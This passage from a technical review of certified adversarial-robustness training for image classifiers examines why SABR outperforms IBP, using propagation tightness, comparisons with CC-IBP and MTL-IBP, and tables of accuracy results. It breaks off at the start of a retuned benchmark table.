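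The shares of active units also give a rough estimate of how much faster than linearly the boxes could grow. As the boxes get larger, a ReLU layer's growth rate rises from its share of active units towards one half. The rate therefore increases by a factor of at most 1.4 for a layer with SABR's average share and 1.9 for one with IBP's. Over six such layers, the factors multiply to about 7 and 48. This estimate keeps the theorem's simplifying assumptions and ignores differences between layers. It suggests that the effect is real but limited, and stronger in networks trained with IBP than in those trained with SABR.

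Müller and colleagues interpret the larger share of active units in the SABR network as a sign of weaker regularization. Later evidence makes this measure look unreliable. Mao and colleagues compared the share of units that clean images activate across several methods, including MTL-IBP and TAPS, which applies IBP to the early layers of a network and runs an attack through the rest. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, MTL-IBP and TAPS left fewer units active than IBP did, yet their networks had higher standard and certified accuracy. At ε = 0.3, both kept more units active than at ε = 0.1, while IBP did not. Mao and colleagues suggest that the ability to keep the units a task needs is what matters. On CIFAR-10, however, none of the certified training methods kept more units active at the larger radius.

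### Growth rates in trained networks

The theory would lead one to expect the smallest growth rates in the IBP network, since IBP training pushes hardest against large boxes. Müller and colleagues measured the row-wise ℓ1 norms in all seven linear and convolutional layers of CNN7, after merging each batch normalization with the layer before it. The table gives the mean for each layer:

| Layer | PGD | SABR | IBP |
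|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 4.56 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Convolution 2 | 11.88 | 3.21 | 2.54 |
| Convolution 3 | 11.29 | 4.19 | 17.81 |
| Convolution 4 | 20.86 | 4.48 | 6.60 |
| Convolution 5 | 22.47 | 5.62 | 31.77 |
| Fully connected | 30.60 | 19.52 | 32.25 |
| Output | 40.07 | 34.32 | 97.20 |

The main text of the SABR paper puts most growth rates between 10 and 100. This range fits the PGD network, but all five convolutional layers of the SABR network have mean growth rates below 6. In both the SABR and IBP networks, the first layer shrinks the average box.

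From the third layer on, the IBP network has larger means than the SABR network, contrary to the expectation. Multiplying the means of all seven layers gives about 170,000 for SABR and 19 million for IBP. If these products were the true growth rates, the IBP network's output boxes would be far larger than SABR's, but the loss curves show that the IBP network has much tighter bounds on the full ball.

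The likely explanation is that a row's norm equals the growth rate only when all inputs to the layer have intervals of the same width. In the IBP network, about three quarters of the ReLUs are off throughout the ball, so their intervals have width zero and their outgoing weights add nothing to the next box. The norms still count those weights in full, so comparing norms doesn't establish which network's boxes grow faster. IBP training seems to keep boxes small by switching units off as well as by reducing weights.

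Compared with PGD, SABR reduces the mean norm by 84% in the first layer but only by 14% in the last. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) identifies a related weakness of small boxes. IBP's boxes grow exponentially with depth whatever their size at the input, so a single λ may regularize the early layers too little or the late layers too much. The same paper introduces TAPS, which replaces IBP with an attack on the late layers, where the boxes are largest.

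## What did later measurements of bound tightness show?

Mao and colleagues measured how much of a box's width comes from IBP's error, which the weight norms in the SABR paper couldn't show. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, they compared IBP's box with the smallest box that contains the network's true outputs. They found that training with smaller boxes leaves IBP's bounds looser, and that a verifier can often certify networks with loose bounds. Both findings support the view that SABR works by regularizing less, but the evidence is mostly correlational, and the one theorem about training relies on assumptions that are hard to meet.

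### Measuring tightness

Propagation tightness, T, is the width of the smallest box divided by the width of IBP's box. In a network of linear layers W₁ to W_L without ReLUs, the two boxes share a centre, and each output has the ratio

T = ( |W_L ⋯ W₁| ε ) / ( |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε ),

where ε stands for a vector with the perturbation radius in every entry. IBP is exact when T is 1. When T is close to 0, nearly all of the box's width is error.

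Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units, with first-layer weights 1 and −0.5 and second-layer weights both equal to 1. Its output is x − 0.5x = 0.5x, so the true radius is 0.5ε. IBP adds the hidden radii, ε and 0.5ε, and gets 1.5ε, so T = 0.5ε / 1.5ε = 1/3.

In the earlier network with two identical hidden units, T is 0.2 with the original output weights and 1 with the alternative weights, although both sets of weights give the same margin. Networks that compute the same function can therefore have different values of T, depending on their weights.

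In a ReLU network, T varies from input to input and the smallest box is intractable to compute. Mao and colleagues therefore use a local version. At a given input, they remove every ReLU that is off, treat the others as linear, and apply the formula above. This is exact for an infinitely small box, in which no ReLU changes state, and an approximation for larger ones.

The approximation agreed closely with an exact solver on CNN3, a three-layer convolutional network. On MNIST, with training at ε = 0.05, the mean relative error stayed below 0.5% for radii up to 0.05 and reached 2.2% at ε = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the local version overestimated T by about 1.2% after IBP training, and the error after PGD training was below 0.3%. However, CNN3 is small, and the approximation could be worse for CNN7 after PGD training, which leaves many more ReLUs unstable.

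### When are IBP's bounds exact?

Mao and colleagues call a network propagation invariant if IBP finds the smallest box for every input box. In a network of two linear layers, every path from an input to an output runs through one hidden unit and contributes the product of its two weights. Mao and colleagues show that such a network is propagation invariant if and only if, for each input and output, no two of these products have opposite signs. The network above fails this condition because its two paths contribute 1 and −0.5.

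Networks without negative weights always meet the condition, but they perform poorly. Other networks can meet it too, but only if the combined matrix W₂W₁ is strongly restricted. Suppose all weights are nonzero, and pick any hidden unit. The sign of each entry of W₂W₁ must match the sign of the corresponding path through that unit, which is the product of the signs of the path's two weights. With d inputs and d outputs, the signs of the unit's 2d weights therefore determine the signs of all d² entries. Flipping all 2d signs at once changes none of the entries' signs, so only 2d − 1 are free. For d = 10, 19 free signs determine the signs of all 100 entries.

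For example, suppose that the outputs are class scores and that brightening one pixel raises the scores of both "cat" and "dog". Brightening any other pixel must then either raise both scores or lower both, so no pixel can help tell cats from dogs by raising one score and lowering the other.

Zero weights relax the restriction. If the first layer passes each input to its own hidden unit, only one path connects each input to each output, so nothing can cancel and IBP is exact for any second layer. Convolutional layers contain many zeros because each unit reads only a small patch of the image. The count of 2d − 1 therefore doesn't apply to CNN7 as a whole, but the restriction still holds for any two inputs and two outputs that share a hidden unit.

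Mao and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Baader, Mirman and Vechev that ReLU networks certifiable with IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. But accuracy depends on which functions a network of practical size can learn in training.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, derive a similar exactness condition for state-space models, which read text token by token and update a state of fixed size. If each update multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, boxes add no error over time when taking the entries' absolute values before multiplying the matrices gives the same result as taking them after. In one example, each update rotates a two-dimensional state and shrinks it by 15%. With inputs of radius ε, the true state stays within 4.7ε of zero, but IBP's radius reaches 93ε after 20 steps and keeps growing. Xie and Alanwar relate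 propagation tightness to classical interval analysis, where this kind of growth has been known since the 1960s.

### Tightness before training

Random weights make T very low, because about half of the paths cancel the other half. For two linear layers with d₁ hidden units and independent, normally distributed weights with mean zero, the ratio of the expected radii is

T(d₁) = √π · Γ((d₁ + 1)/2) / ( d₁ · Γ(d₁/2) ) ≈ √( π / (2d₁) ),

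where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. A sum of d₁ terms with random signs grows like √d₁, while the sum of their absolute values grows like d₁. T is 0.79 for two hidden units and 0.056 for 500, and a network needs four times the width for T to halve.

Depth has a much larger effect. For L linear layers, T is at most T(d_min)^⌊L/2⌋, where d_min is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. With seven layers and a d_min of 500, T is at most about 0.0002.

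Adding a ReLU layer to a wide two-layer network raises T by a factor of about √2. Roughly half the units are off at any given input, which has the same effect as halving the width. In simulations on MNIST, Mao and colleagues measured factors of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, close to the predicted 1.414.

Rescaling the weights does not change the tightness T, so the initialization by Shi and colleagues keeps IBP's boxes from growing but leaves them just as loose. When Mao and colleagues made networks deeper using this initialization, T fell exponentially with depth, while the IBP loss decreased slightly.

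### Does IBP training raise tightness?

Theorem 3.9 of the paper gives conditions under which it does. The theorem is about linear networks of any depth and compares the average IBP loss, R(ε), with the average ordinary loss, R(0). Its conclusion is

⟨ ∇(R(ε) − R(0)), ∇T ⟩ ≤ 0.

Gradient descent moves against the gradient of the loss, so the part of the update that comes from using boxes cannot lower T, at least for small steps.

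The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that T is the same for every pair of input and output. For the second, write W* for an entry of |W_L ⋯ W₁| and W† for the same entry of |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|. The proof requires

‖∇W*‖ / W* ≤ ½ · ‖∇W†‖ / W†,

which means that the true product must be at most half as sensitive to the weights as IBP's product, in relative terms. The theorem as printed has W* in both denominators, but the proof uses W† on the right, which makes the requirement stricter.

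No network with only two linear layers can meet this requirement. Differentiating either product with respect to one weight gives the other weight on the path, up to sign, so the two gradients have equal length. W* is never larger than W†, so the left side is always at least twice the right side. In the example with T = 1/3, both gradients have length 1.80, so the left side is 3.6 and the right side is 0.6. The printed version of the requirement fails as well.

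T can still rise when the assumption fails, but it can also fall. Here are two networks that both compute 0.5x and both have an IBP radius of 1.5ε, before and after one gradient step of size 0.1 that lowers only the IBP radius:

| First-layer weights | Second-layer weights | T before | T after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −0.5 | 1, 1 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 2, −0.5 | 0.5, 1 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

In the second network, the step weakens the larger path too much. Networks with three or more layers can satisfy the assumption, but nothing guarantees that trained ones do. The theorem therefore only weakly supports the claim that IBP training tightens bounds in general.

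Mao and colleagues trained CNN3 on CIFAR-10 with IBP, SABR and PGD at radii ε from 0.00001 to 0.05. Bound tightness T rose with ε under IBP and SABR until it reached 0.98, but barely changed under PGD. The networks with tighter bounds had much lower standard accuracy.

That sacrifice led to higher certified accuracy only at larger radii. The IBP-based methods had lower certified accuracy than PGD up to ε = 0.005 (about 1.3/255) and higher certified accuracy from ε = 0.01 (about 2.6/255). MN-BaB can evidently certify many images for a small PGD-trained network when the radius is small enough, even though it certified almost none for the larger PGD-trained networks in the later benchmark.

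### The Lean formalization

The November 2026 version of the paper includes a note on formalizing its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The appendix of this version states three results more carefully than the main text:

- The theorem that limits the signs requires certain weights to be nonzero. The appendix specifies that this applies to every hidden unit.
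- For the width formula, the appendix adds that the two layers are independent of each other and that the weights have positive variance.
- The main text gives the factor of √2 for ReLU networks without qualification. In the appendix, it holds only in the limit of infinite width.

Formalization tends to expose gaps like these, though Mao and colleagues may have made the changes for other reasons. None of the changes affects the experiments.

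A Lean proof establishes that a conclusion follows from its formal assumptions, but not that real networks satisfy them, so Theorem 3.9 can be formally correct and still cover no two-layer network. The formal statement can also differ from the printed one, and the mismatched denominator shows that even a theorem and its written proof can differ. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that Lean can verify that a statement is well formed but not that it expresses what its author intended.

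### Box radius and tightness in SABR networks

Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 with SABR on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 to see how λ affects tightness. As they lowered λ from 1, T fell steeply and both standard and certified accuracy rose until λ reached 0.4, where T dropped below 0.5. IBP training had therefore made the bounds tighter than certification required.

The turning point is well above the λ of 0.1 in the original recipe for this radius. This may be partly because Mao and colleagues limited MN-BaB to 200 seconds per image in this experiment, compared with 1,000 in their main results, and the best box size is larger when the verifier is weaker. The original recipe also shrinks unstable ReLUs, which changes the best λ.

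A second experiment separated the effect of the small box's size from that of the ball's size. Mao and colleagues trained CNN3 on CIFAR-10 with three values of λ and a range of ε, then plotted T against the box radius r = λε. T depended mainly on r and much less on ε. For example, training at ε = 0.02 with λ = 0.1 should give about the same T as training at ε = 0.01 with λ = 0.2. MNIST showed the same pattern except at ε above 0.2, and for a given r, smaller ε gave slightly higher T.

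This is the paper's most informative result about SABR. In IBP training, r equals ε, so a network trained for a larger ball must also have tighter bounds. In SABR, the attack ranges over the whole ball while the small box determines how tight the bounds become, so the size of the ball and the tightness of the bounds can vary separately. The result doesn't test Müller and colleagues' argument that boxes grow faster than linearly, because T compares two output boxes for the same input box, regardless of how large they are.

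Mao and colleagues saw a similar trend with STAPS, which propagates SABR's small box through the early layers and runs an attack through the rest. As the attack covered more ReLU layers, T fell and both accuracies rose. The changes were smaller than in the λ experiment because STAPS starts from SABR rather than full IBP.

### Five training methods compared

Mao and colleagues also compared T across methods on CIFAR-10, using a four-layer convolutional network. They took the accuracies of COLT and IBP-R from earlier papers and list no certified accuracy for PGD:

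| Training | ε | T | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
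| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At both radii, standard accuracy falls with every increase in T. Certified accuracy at 2/255 is highest for IBP-R, whose T is only 0.033, so the value of 0.5 from the λ experiment isn't a general threshold. At 8/255, the two methods with the tightest bounds have the highest certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues conclude that high tightness is neither necessary nor sufficient for high certified robustness.

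The table also fits the finding about box radius. If the SABR networks used the original λ values, their box radii were 0.2/255 and 5.6/255, while IBP's were 2/255 and 8/255. T would then increase with radius across the four networks, from 0.182 to 0.803, 0.950 and 0.977. The larger box would explain why SABR at the larger ε has a higher T than IBP at the smaller one.

At 8/255, however, SABR and IBP differ by only 0.027 in T but by six points in standard accuracy. This may be because small differences matter more when T is close to 1. IBP's error makes up 5% of the box's width for the SABR network and 2.3% for the IBP network, so the SABR network has about twice as much room for cancellation. Another possible explanation is that SABR improves accuracy in some way that T doesn't measure.

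The comparison doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because the methods differ in much more than tightness. The λ experiment is better controlled, but changing λ also changes the training loss, so lower tightness could be a side effect of whatever raises accuracy. Theorem 3.9 doesn't settle the question either, because it covers linear networks trained with IBP on the full ball, not ReLU networks trained with SABR. A direct test would keep SABR's box and attack the same and add a loss term that raises or lowers tightness.

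### Wider and deeper networks

Before training, T falls exponentially with depth but only with the square root of width, so Mao and colleagues expected certified training to benefit more from wider networks than from deeper ones. They used IBP to train networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and measured the share of training images that IBP could certify. This share rose up to seven layers and then fell, even though extra layers normally help a network fit its training data. T fell up to seven layers and then rose, and Mao and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign of heavy regularization in the deepest networks. When they increased the width of CNN7 from half to 16 times the standard, the share rose throughout, with diminishing gains, and T slowly fell.

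Theorem 3.10 gives another reason to prefer width. Suppose the data have d coordinates but lie in a k-dimensional subspace. Two linear layers with k hidden units between them can reproduce every data point exactly, but they can't do the same for boxes. If the subspace has a random orientation and d is much larger than k, the smallest output box is about 0.8√k times as wide as the input box, and IBP's is about 0.64k times as wide. For k = 100, these factors are 8 and 64. With d hidden units, the network could pass each coordinate through separately and keep the box unchanged.

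Mao and colleagues then widened CNN7 and trained it with SABR:

| Benchmark | Increase in width | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 4× | 98.99% → 98.99% | 98.20% → 98.32% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 4× | 98.82% → 98.48% | 93.38% → 93.85% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2× | 79.24% → 79.89% | 62.84% → 63.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2× | 50.78% → 51.56% | 34.12% → 34.95% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2× | 28.63% → 28.97% | 21.21% → 21.36% |

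The gains in certified accuracy range from 0.12 to 0.83 points. Mao and colleagues report no measure of variation between runs, so gains this small are unconvincing on their own. But all five changes are gains, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. At 8/255, the wider network's certified accuracy is still below the 35.13% that Müller and colleagues reported at the standard width.

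IBP-R gained more from doubling the width at 2/255, where its certified accuracy rose from 60.87% to 62.03% and its standard accuracy from 78.43% to 80.46%. Plain IBP's certified accuracy at 8/255 fell from 34.17% to 33.98% in Mao and colleagues' table, although they write that width improved certified accuracy in all settings.

The largest gain came from widening a much narrower network. Mao and colleagues trained a fully connected network with six hidden layers on MNIST at ε = 0.1. Increasing each layer from 100 to 400 units raised certified accuracy from 67.7% to 79.9%, while T fell from 0.871 to 0.803. This agrees with Müller and colleagues' remark that narrow networks are easier to over-regularize.

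Mao and colleagues point out that even the small gains on CNN7 are similar in size to those from several years of new training methods. A comparison between methods is therefore unreliable if one used a wider network.

### Later tests of the explanation

Later papers have mostly repeated the regularization explanation without testing it. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025), for example, attributes SABR's better accuracy to smaller approximation errors and less over-regularization, as the original paper did.

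*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* includes a small test on networks that compress and reconstruct images. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the researchers replaced the full box with a box one-tenth as wide around an adversarial example. The baseline score, where lower is better, improved by 13%, from 0.0062 to 0.0054, while the certified score improved by about 1%, from 0.0153 to 0.0151. Weaker regularization would produce a large gain on the baseline, so the account may extend beyond classifiers. But the researchers describe the test as preliminary, and the change in the certified score is too small to be good evidence that smaller boxes also improve the guarantees.

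## Does the method work because it estimates the worst-case loss better?

Müller and colleagues attribute SABR's results to weaker regularization, but they also argue that the IBP loss of a small, well-placed box is often "a good proxy for the worst-case loss" over the whole ball. Later experiments cast doubt on this second explanation. The closest estimate of the worst-case loss does not reliably give the best network, and losses that use no small box perform about as well.

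### Comparing SABR's bounds with exact margins

Testing the claim requires the true worst case, which takes too long to compute for CNN7. Müller and colleagues therefore trained two small networks on MNIST at ε = 0.1, one with IBP and one with SABR at λ = 0.1. Each had two convolutional layers and one linear layer. For the first 100 test images, they found the largest margin in the ball by mixed-integer linear programming, an exact method that treats the on/off state of each unstable ReLU as a variable. They compared it with three estimates:

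- IBP's bound on the full ball.
- SABR's bound, computed as in training with an eight-step attack.
- The largest margin found by a stronger PGD attack, with 50 steps and three restarts for each wrong class.

SABR's bounds had the smallest average error. IBP's were always too high, especially on the SABR network, and PGD's were always too low. SABR's were sometimes above the exact value and often below it.

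This test used only 100 images and three-layer networks on an easy dataset. IBP's error grows with depth, so SABR's bounds could be less accurate on CNN7. The test also used a λ of 0.1, while the main MNIST recipe uses 0.4 for this radius.

The result is also less surprising than it seems. For a fixed network and attack point, SABR's bound rises continuously with λ from the attack's underestimate to IBP's overestimate, so it must equal the exact value at some λ. The same is true of any other quantity that varies continuously between those two estimates.

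An accurate loss value also doesn't help training by itself. Adding 5 to every image's loss would ruin the estimate, but the gradients, and therefore the trained network, would stay the same. A better estimate can help only if its gradients are also closer to those of the true worst-case loss, and the comparison didn't measure that.

### Other losses with the same two ends

De Palma and colleagues tested whether SABR's small box is needed at all. SABR is one of the losses they call expressive, which move continuously, without falling, from the attack's loss to the IBP loss as a parameter α (λ for SABR) goes from 0 to 1. Two simpler examples combine the attack point x_adv with IBP's margin bounds m̄ᵢ on the full ball:

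- CC-IBP averages the margins, putting (1 − α)mᵢ(x_adv) + αm̄ᵢ into the cross-entropy.
- MTL-IBP averages the losses, using (1 − α)L(x_adv) + α times the IBP loss.

On the earlier network with two identical hidden units, the margin is −1 at the attack point and IBP's bound is 3. CC-IBP uses a margin of −1 + 4α, which equals SABR's bound when λ = α. At α = 0.1, CC-IBP and SABR both have a loss of 0.44, while MTL-IBP's is 0.59. MTL-IBP's loss is never below CC-IBP's at the same α, because cross-entropy is convex.

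If the attack on the two-peak network goes to the right peak, SABR's bound at λ = 0.1 is 1, however high the left peak is. But CC-IBP's margin at α = 0.1 is 1.25, and it rises to 3.5 if the weight behind the left peak increases from 5 to 50. CC-IBP's average always includes some of the bound on the full ball, so training still pushes down a peak that the attack missed.

Despite this difference, the losses gave similar results after careful tuning. When De Palma and colleagues retrained SABR on TinyImageNet with their CC-IBP settings, its standard accuracy rose from the original 28.85% to 38.68%, compared with 38.61% for CC-IBP. Most of the earlier gap therefore came from the settings, not the form of the loss.

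### Does a closer estimate give a better network?

De Palma and colleagues also directly tested the link between approximation and performance. They trained CNN7 on 80% of CIFAR-10's training images with SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, and kept the other 20% for validation. For each loss, they tried five values of α (λ for SABR), from 0.001 to 0.03 at ε = 2/255 and from 0.3 to 0.7 at 8/255.

They used a branch-and-bound estimate in place of the exact worst-case loss on the first 100 validation images. They ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin and put the resulting upper bounds into the cross-entropy. This estimate is never below the worst-case loss, but it can be above it because the search may run out of time and because different margins can reach their maximum at different inputs.

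They then picked two settings for each loss. One had the lowest sum of the branch-and-bound loss and the ordinary loss on clean images, which was their measure of the best trade-off. The other had the smallest average difference between the training loss and the branch-and-bound loss. They retrained both on all the training images and verified them on the test set, with up to 600 seconds per image. The table gives standard and certified accuracy in per cent, with α or λ in brackets:

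| ε | Loss | Best validation trade-off | Closest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.69 / 63.33 (0.01) | 81.48 / 60.01 (0.003) |
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.95 / 63.70 (0.01) | 81.93 / 61.12 (0.003) |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.26 / 63.33 (0.007) | 79.86 / 62.43 (0.003) |
| 8/255 | SABR | 57.23 / 33.47 (0.4) | 51.95 / 35.01 (0.7) |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 53.62 / 35.11 (0.5) | 51.45 / 35.29 (0.7) |
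| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 57.15 / 33.84 (0.3) | 57.15 / 33.84 (0.3) |

The network with the closest estimate of the worst-case loss had the highest sum of standard and certified accuracy in only one of six cases, MTL-IBP at 8/255. The best trade-offs came from training losses above the branch-and-bound loss at 2/255 and below it at 8/255.

In every row, however, the closest estimate was no worse on at least one of the two accuracies. It gave higher standard accuracy but lower certified accuracy at 2/255, and the reverse for SABR and CC-IBP at 8/255. The experiment is good evidence that closeness is an unreliable guide for choosing λ, but it doesn't show that closer estimates make networks worse overall.

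The evidence at 8/255 is weaker for two further reasons. A training loss below the branch-and-bound loss may still be above the true worst-case loss. Also, the largest λ tried was 0.7, and a larger one might have given a closer estimate.

At a target radius of 2/255, the best training losses exceeded the branch-and-bound upper bound, so they were overestimates. This may be partly because the attack could search a ball of radius 4.2/255, more than twice the target radius. The result therefore suggests that the closest estimate for the target ball isn't the best training loss, but a good estimate for a somewhat larger ball could still be useful.

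The larger radius also moved SABR's small box. With λ = 0.01, if the attack pushes a coordinate to the edge, the box spans perturbations of about 4.12/255 to 4.2/255 in that coordinate, entirely outside the target ball. This network still beat the original SABR network's standard accuracy (79.24%) and certified accuracy (62.84%). De Palma and colleagues conclude that SABR's performance depends on expressivity, not on finding a part of the target ball that contains the worst input. They note that this may conflict with the original explanation.

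### Better estimation as the explanation

SABR probably doesn't owe its success to a better estimate of the worst-case loss. If it did, training on the exact worst-case loss should work even better. That is doubtful, because certified accuracy requires a proof as well as robustness, and the worst-case loss measures only robustness. Minimizing it doesn't directly favor weights that make proofs easy. PGD training, which tries to minimize this loss without using bounds, produces networks that verifiers can hardly certify.

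The attack matters at small radii. When De Palma and colleagues replaced CC-IBP's attack point with the clean image at a radius of 2/255, certified accuracy fell from 63.78% to 38.80%, even though they raised α to make the network easier to verify. Centring SABR's box on the clean image had a similar effect. A one-step attack reached 62.94%, so the attack needs to find harmful inputs, but not necessarily the most harmful one.

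At 8/255, CC-IBP without an attack reached 57.95% standard and 33.21% certified accuracy, close to the accuracies of the SABR network with the best validation trade-off, even though the loss on the clean image is a poor estimate of the worst-case loss at this radius. But the IBP part has a much larger weight than at 2/255 and may provide most of the robustness by itself.

### Adjustable regularization as the explanation

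SABR may instead work because λ sets how strongly IBP regularizes the network. If so, other smooth ways of adjusting this strength should give similar results once tuned. The table supports this at 2/255, where the three networks with the best validation trade-offs are within 0.7 points of each other on standard accuracy and 0.4 on certified accuracy.

Kaulen and colleagues found a similar pattern with a broader search. SABR and MTL-IBP were nearly equal on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At the smaller radii, SABR did better where standard accuracy was high and MTL-IBP did better where certified accuracy was high, so the form of the loss may still have some effect.

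Their results also suggest that expressivity isn't strictly necessary at 8/255, where some of the best networks were trained with a mixture of the IBP loss and the ordinary loss on clean images. That mixture is adjustable but not expressive, because one end of its range is the clean loss rather than the adversarial loss.

Expressivity does not guarantee good results either. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) trained a deeper network, PreActResNet18, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a short schedule. They tuned MTL-IBP and a third expressive loss, Exp-IBP, to maximize the share of images that IBP can certify. That share was almost 20% with Exp-IBP but negligible with MTL-IBP.

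Exp-IBP multiplies L(x_adv)^(1−α) by the IBP loss raised to the power α. In a deep network whose boxes have grown very large, the IBP loss can reach a million. With MTL-IBP, an α of 0.000001 then adds 1 to the total loss, but only 0.001 once the IBP loss has fallen to 1,000, which is too little to matter. A much larger α would make the initial loss enormous. With Exp-IBP at α = 0.1, every tenfold drop in the IBP loss reduces the total by about 21%, whatever the starting size. CNN7's initialization and long training schedule keep the boxes small, which probably explains why MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP behave alike on that network.

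AD-CERT, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), keeps the plain IBP loss but replaces the adversarial loss with a distillation term, which trains the network to imitate a teacher's class scores. This term isn't meant as a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so the method fits the idea of balancing two training objectives better than the idea of estimating the worst-case loss.

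Adjustable regularization is a weak explanation by itself, though. It explains why an intermediate amount of regularization works well, but not what changes inside the network.

### Tightness as the explanation

The SABR experiments by Mao and colleagues suggest that the box radius matters because it controls how tight IBP's bounds become. If tightness is what matters, networks with equally tight bounds should have similar accuracies, regardless of the loss used to train them.

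A small radius can't be essential, because CC-IBP and MTL-IBP use the full ball and do as well as SABR. They can leave IBP's bounds loose by giving the IBP loss a small weight instead. The best CC-IBP and MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 used weights of 0.01 and 0.004. IBP alone certified 0.00% of the test images for both networks, while branch and bound certified more than 63%. Mao and colleagues write that tightness depends on both the weight of the IBP loss and the size of the box.

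Tightness can't explain everything either. In their comparison of training methods at 2/255, IBP-R had much looser bounds than SABR but higher certified accuracy.

The tightness explanation is compatible with adjustable regularization, since the regularization may change tightness. A weaker version of the better-estimation explanation is compatible with both. In this version, the attack has to supply harmful inputs whenever the IBP part is too weak to make the network robust. The effects are hard to separate because a stronger attack can also reduce IBP's error. In the PreActResNet18 experiments, PGD training with more attack steps produced networks with lower IBP losses.

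### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most direct test of this explanation would be to train on the exact worst-case loss. On a network as small as those in the MNIST comparison, mixed-integer programming could find the worst input for each training image, and the update could lower the loss at that input. The training loss would then be exact and would not depend on IBP's bounds. If SABR works because it estimates the worst-case loss better, this network should have more certified images than a SABR network with similar standard accuracy. If regularization matters instead, the network should be robust but slow to verify. The verifier would need a short time limit, because a small network may be easy to certify however it was trained.

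The reverse experiment would regularize the bounds without estimating the worst-case loss. De Palma, Durand and colleagues add a suitable penalty, ForwAbs, to the adversarial loss. It multiplies the input box's width by |W₁|, |W₂| and so on through the last layer, ignoring the ReLUs, and adds up the output widths. For given weights, the penalty is the same for every image, so it can't estimate the worst-case loss for a particular image. On PreActResNet18, ForwAbs lowered the IBP loss about as far as MTL-IBP did, while a strong ℓ1 penalty did not.

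Their study was mainly about accuracy under attack. Running a complete verifier on CNN7 networks trained with ForwAbs would show whether the penalty can replace SABR's small box. If it can, the next step would be to tune SABR, CC-IBP and ForwAbs to the same tightness and compare their accuracies. Similar accuracies would support tightness as the explanation, but large differences would mean the regularization also works in some other way.

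## How well do the resulting networks perform?

SABR works best against small perturbations. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, a well-tuned SABR network classifies about 82% of clean images correctly, and a verifier can certify about 64%. At 8/255, the figures are about 55% and 35%, and plain IBP does nearly as well when researchers tune it with the same care.

### The 2023 results

Müller and colleagues compared SABR with earlier methods on five benchmarks. Each entry gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent:

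| Benchmark | IBP | SortNet | SABR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.84 / 97.95 | 99.01 / 98.14 | 99.23 / 98.22 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.67 / 93.10 | 98.46 / 93.40 | 98.75 / 93.40 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.72 / 56.94 | 79.24 / 62.84 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 52.38 / 35.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.92 / 17.87 | 25.69 / 18.18 | 28.85 / 20.46 |

SABR beat IBP on both standard and certified accuracy in every row. Its lead in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was ten points at 2/255 but only 0.16 points at 8/255, or 16 of the 10,000 test images. IBP-R came closer than IBP at 2/255, with 78.19% standard and 61.97% certified accuracy, each about a point below SABR. SABR's main advance was to do well at both radii, since IBP-R and COLT certified less than 28% at 8/255.

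The comparison favoured SABR in one respect, because Müller and colleagues verified their own networks with MN-BaB, while the published figures for IBP and CROWN-IBP came from much weaker interval bounds. In an appendix, they also ran MN-BaB on the other groups' networks. At 8/255, the IBP network's certified accuracy rose to 35.30%, about the same as the SABR network's 35.25% in the same test. At this radius, SABR therefore improved standard accuracy by three percentage points but did not improve certified accuracy.

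No IBP network was available for the same check at 2/255. CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy rose from 53.97% to 58.19%, which halved SABR's lead. A stronger verifier could not have closed the remaining gap, because only 59.58% of images withstood attack on the CROWN-IBP network, less than the 62.57% that MN-BaB certified for SABR.

SortNet, which Bohang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces the usual layers with functions based on ℓ∞ distance, so no class score can change by more than the largest change to any input coordinate. If the right class leads every other class by more than 2ε on the clean image, no perturbation in the ball can change the prediction. At 8/255, SortNet had higher standard accuracy than SABR, and its certified accuracy was five points higher. It did much worse at 2/255. Müller and colleagues also point out that it can give guarantees against only one type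 of perturbation at a time.

### Retuning every method

The 2023 table combined results from different codebases, architectures and verifiers. For *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues retrained the main methods in one codebase and searched a grid of settings for each, with up to 250 evaluations. They tuned for certified accuracy. These are their results, with the better of TAPS and STAPS in one column:

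| Benchmark | IBP | SABR | TAPS or STAPS | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
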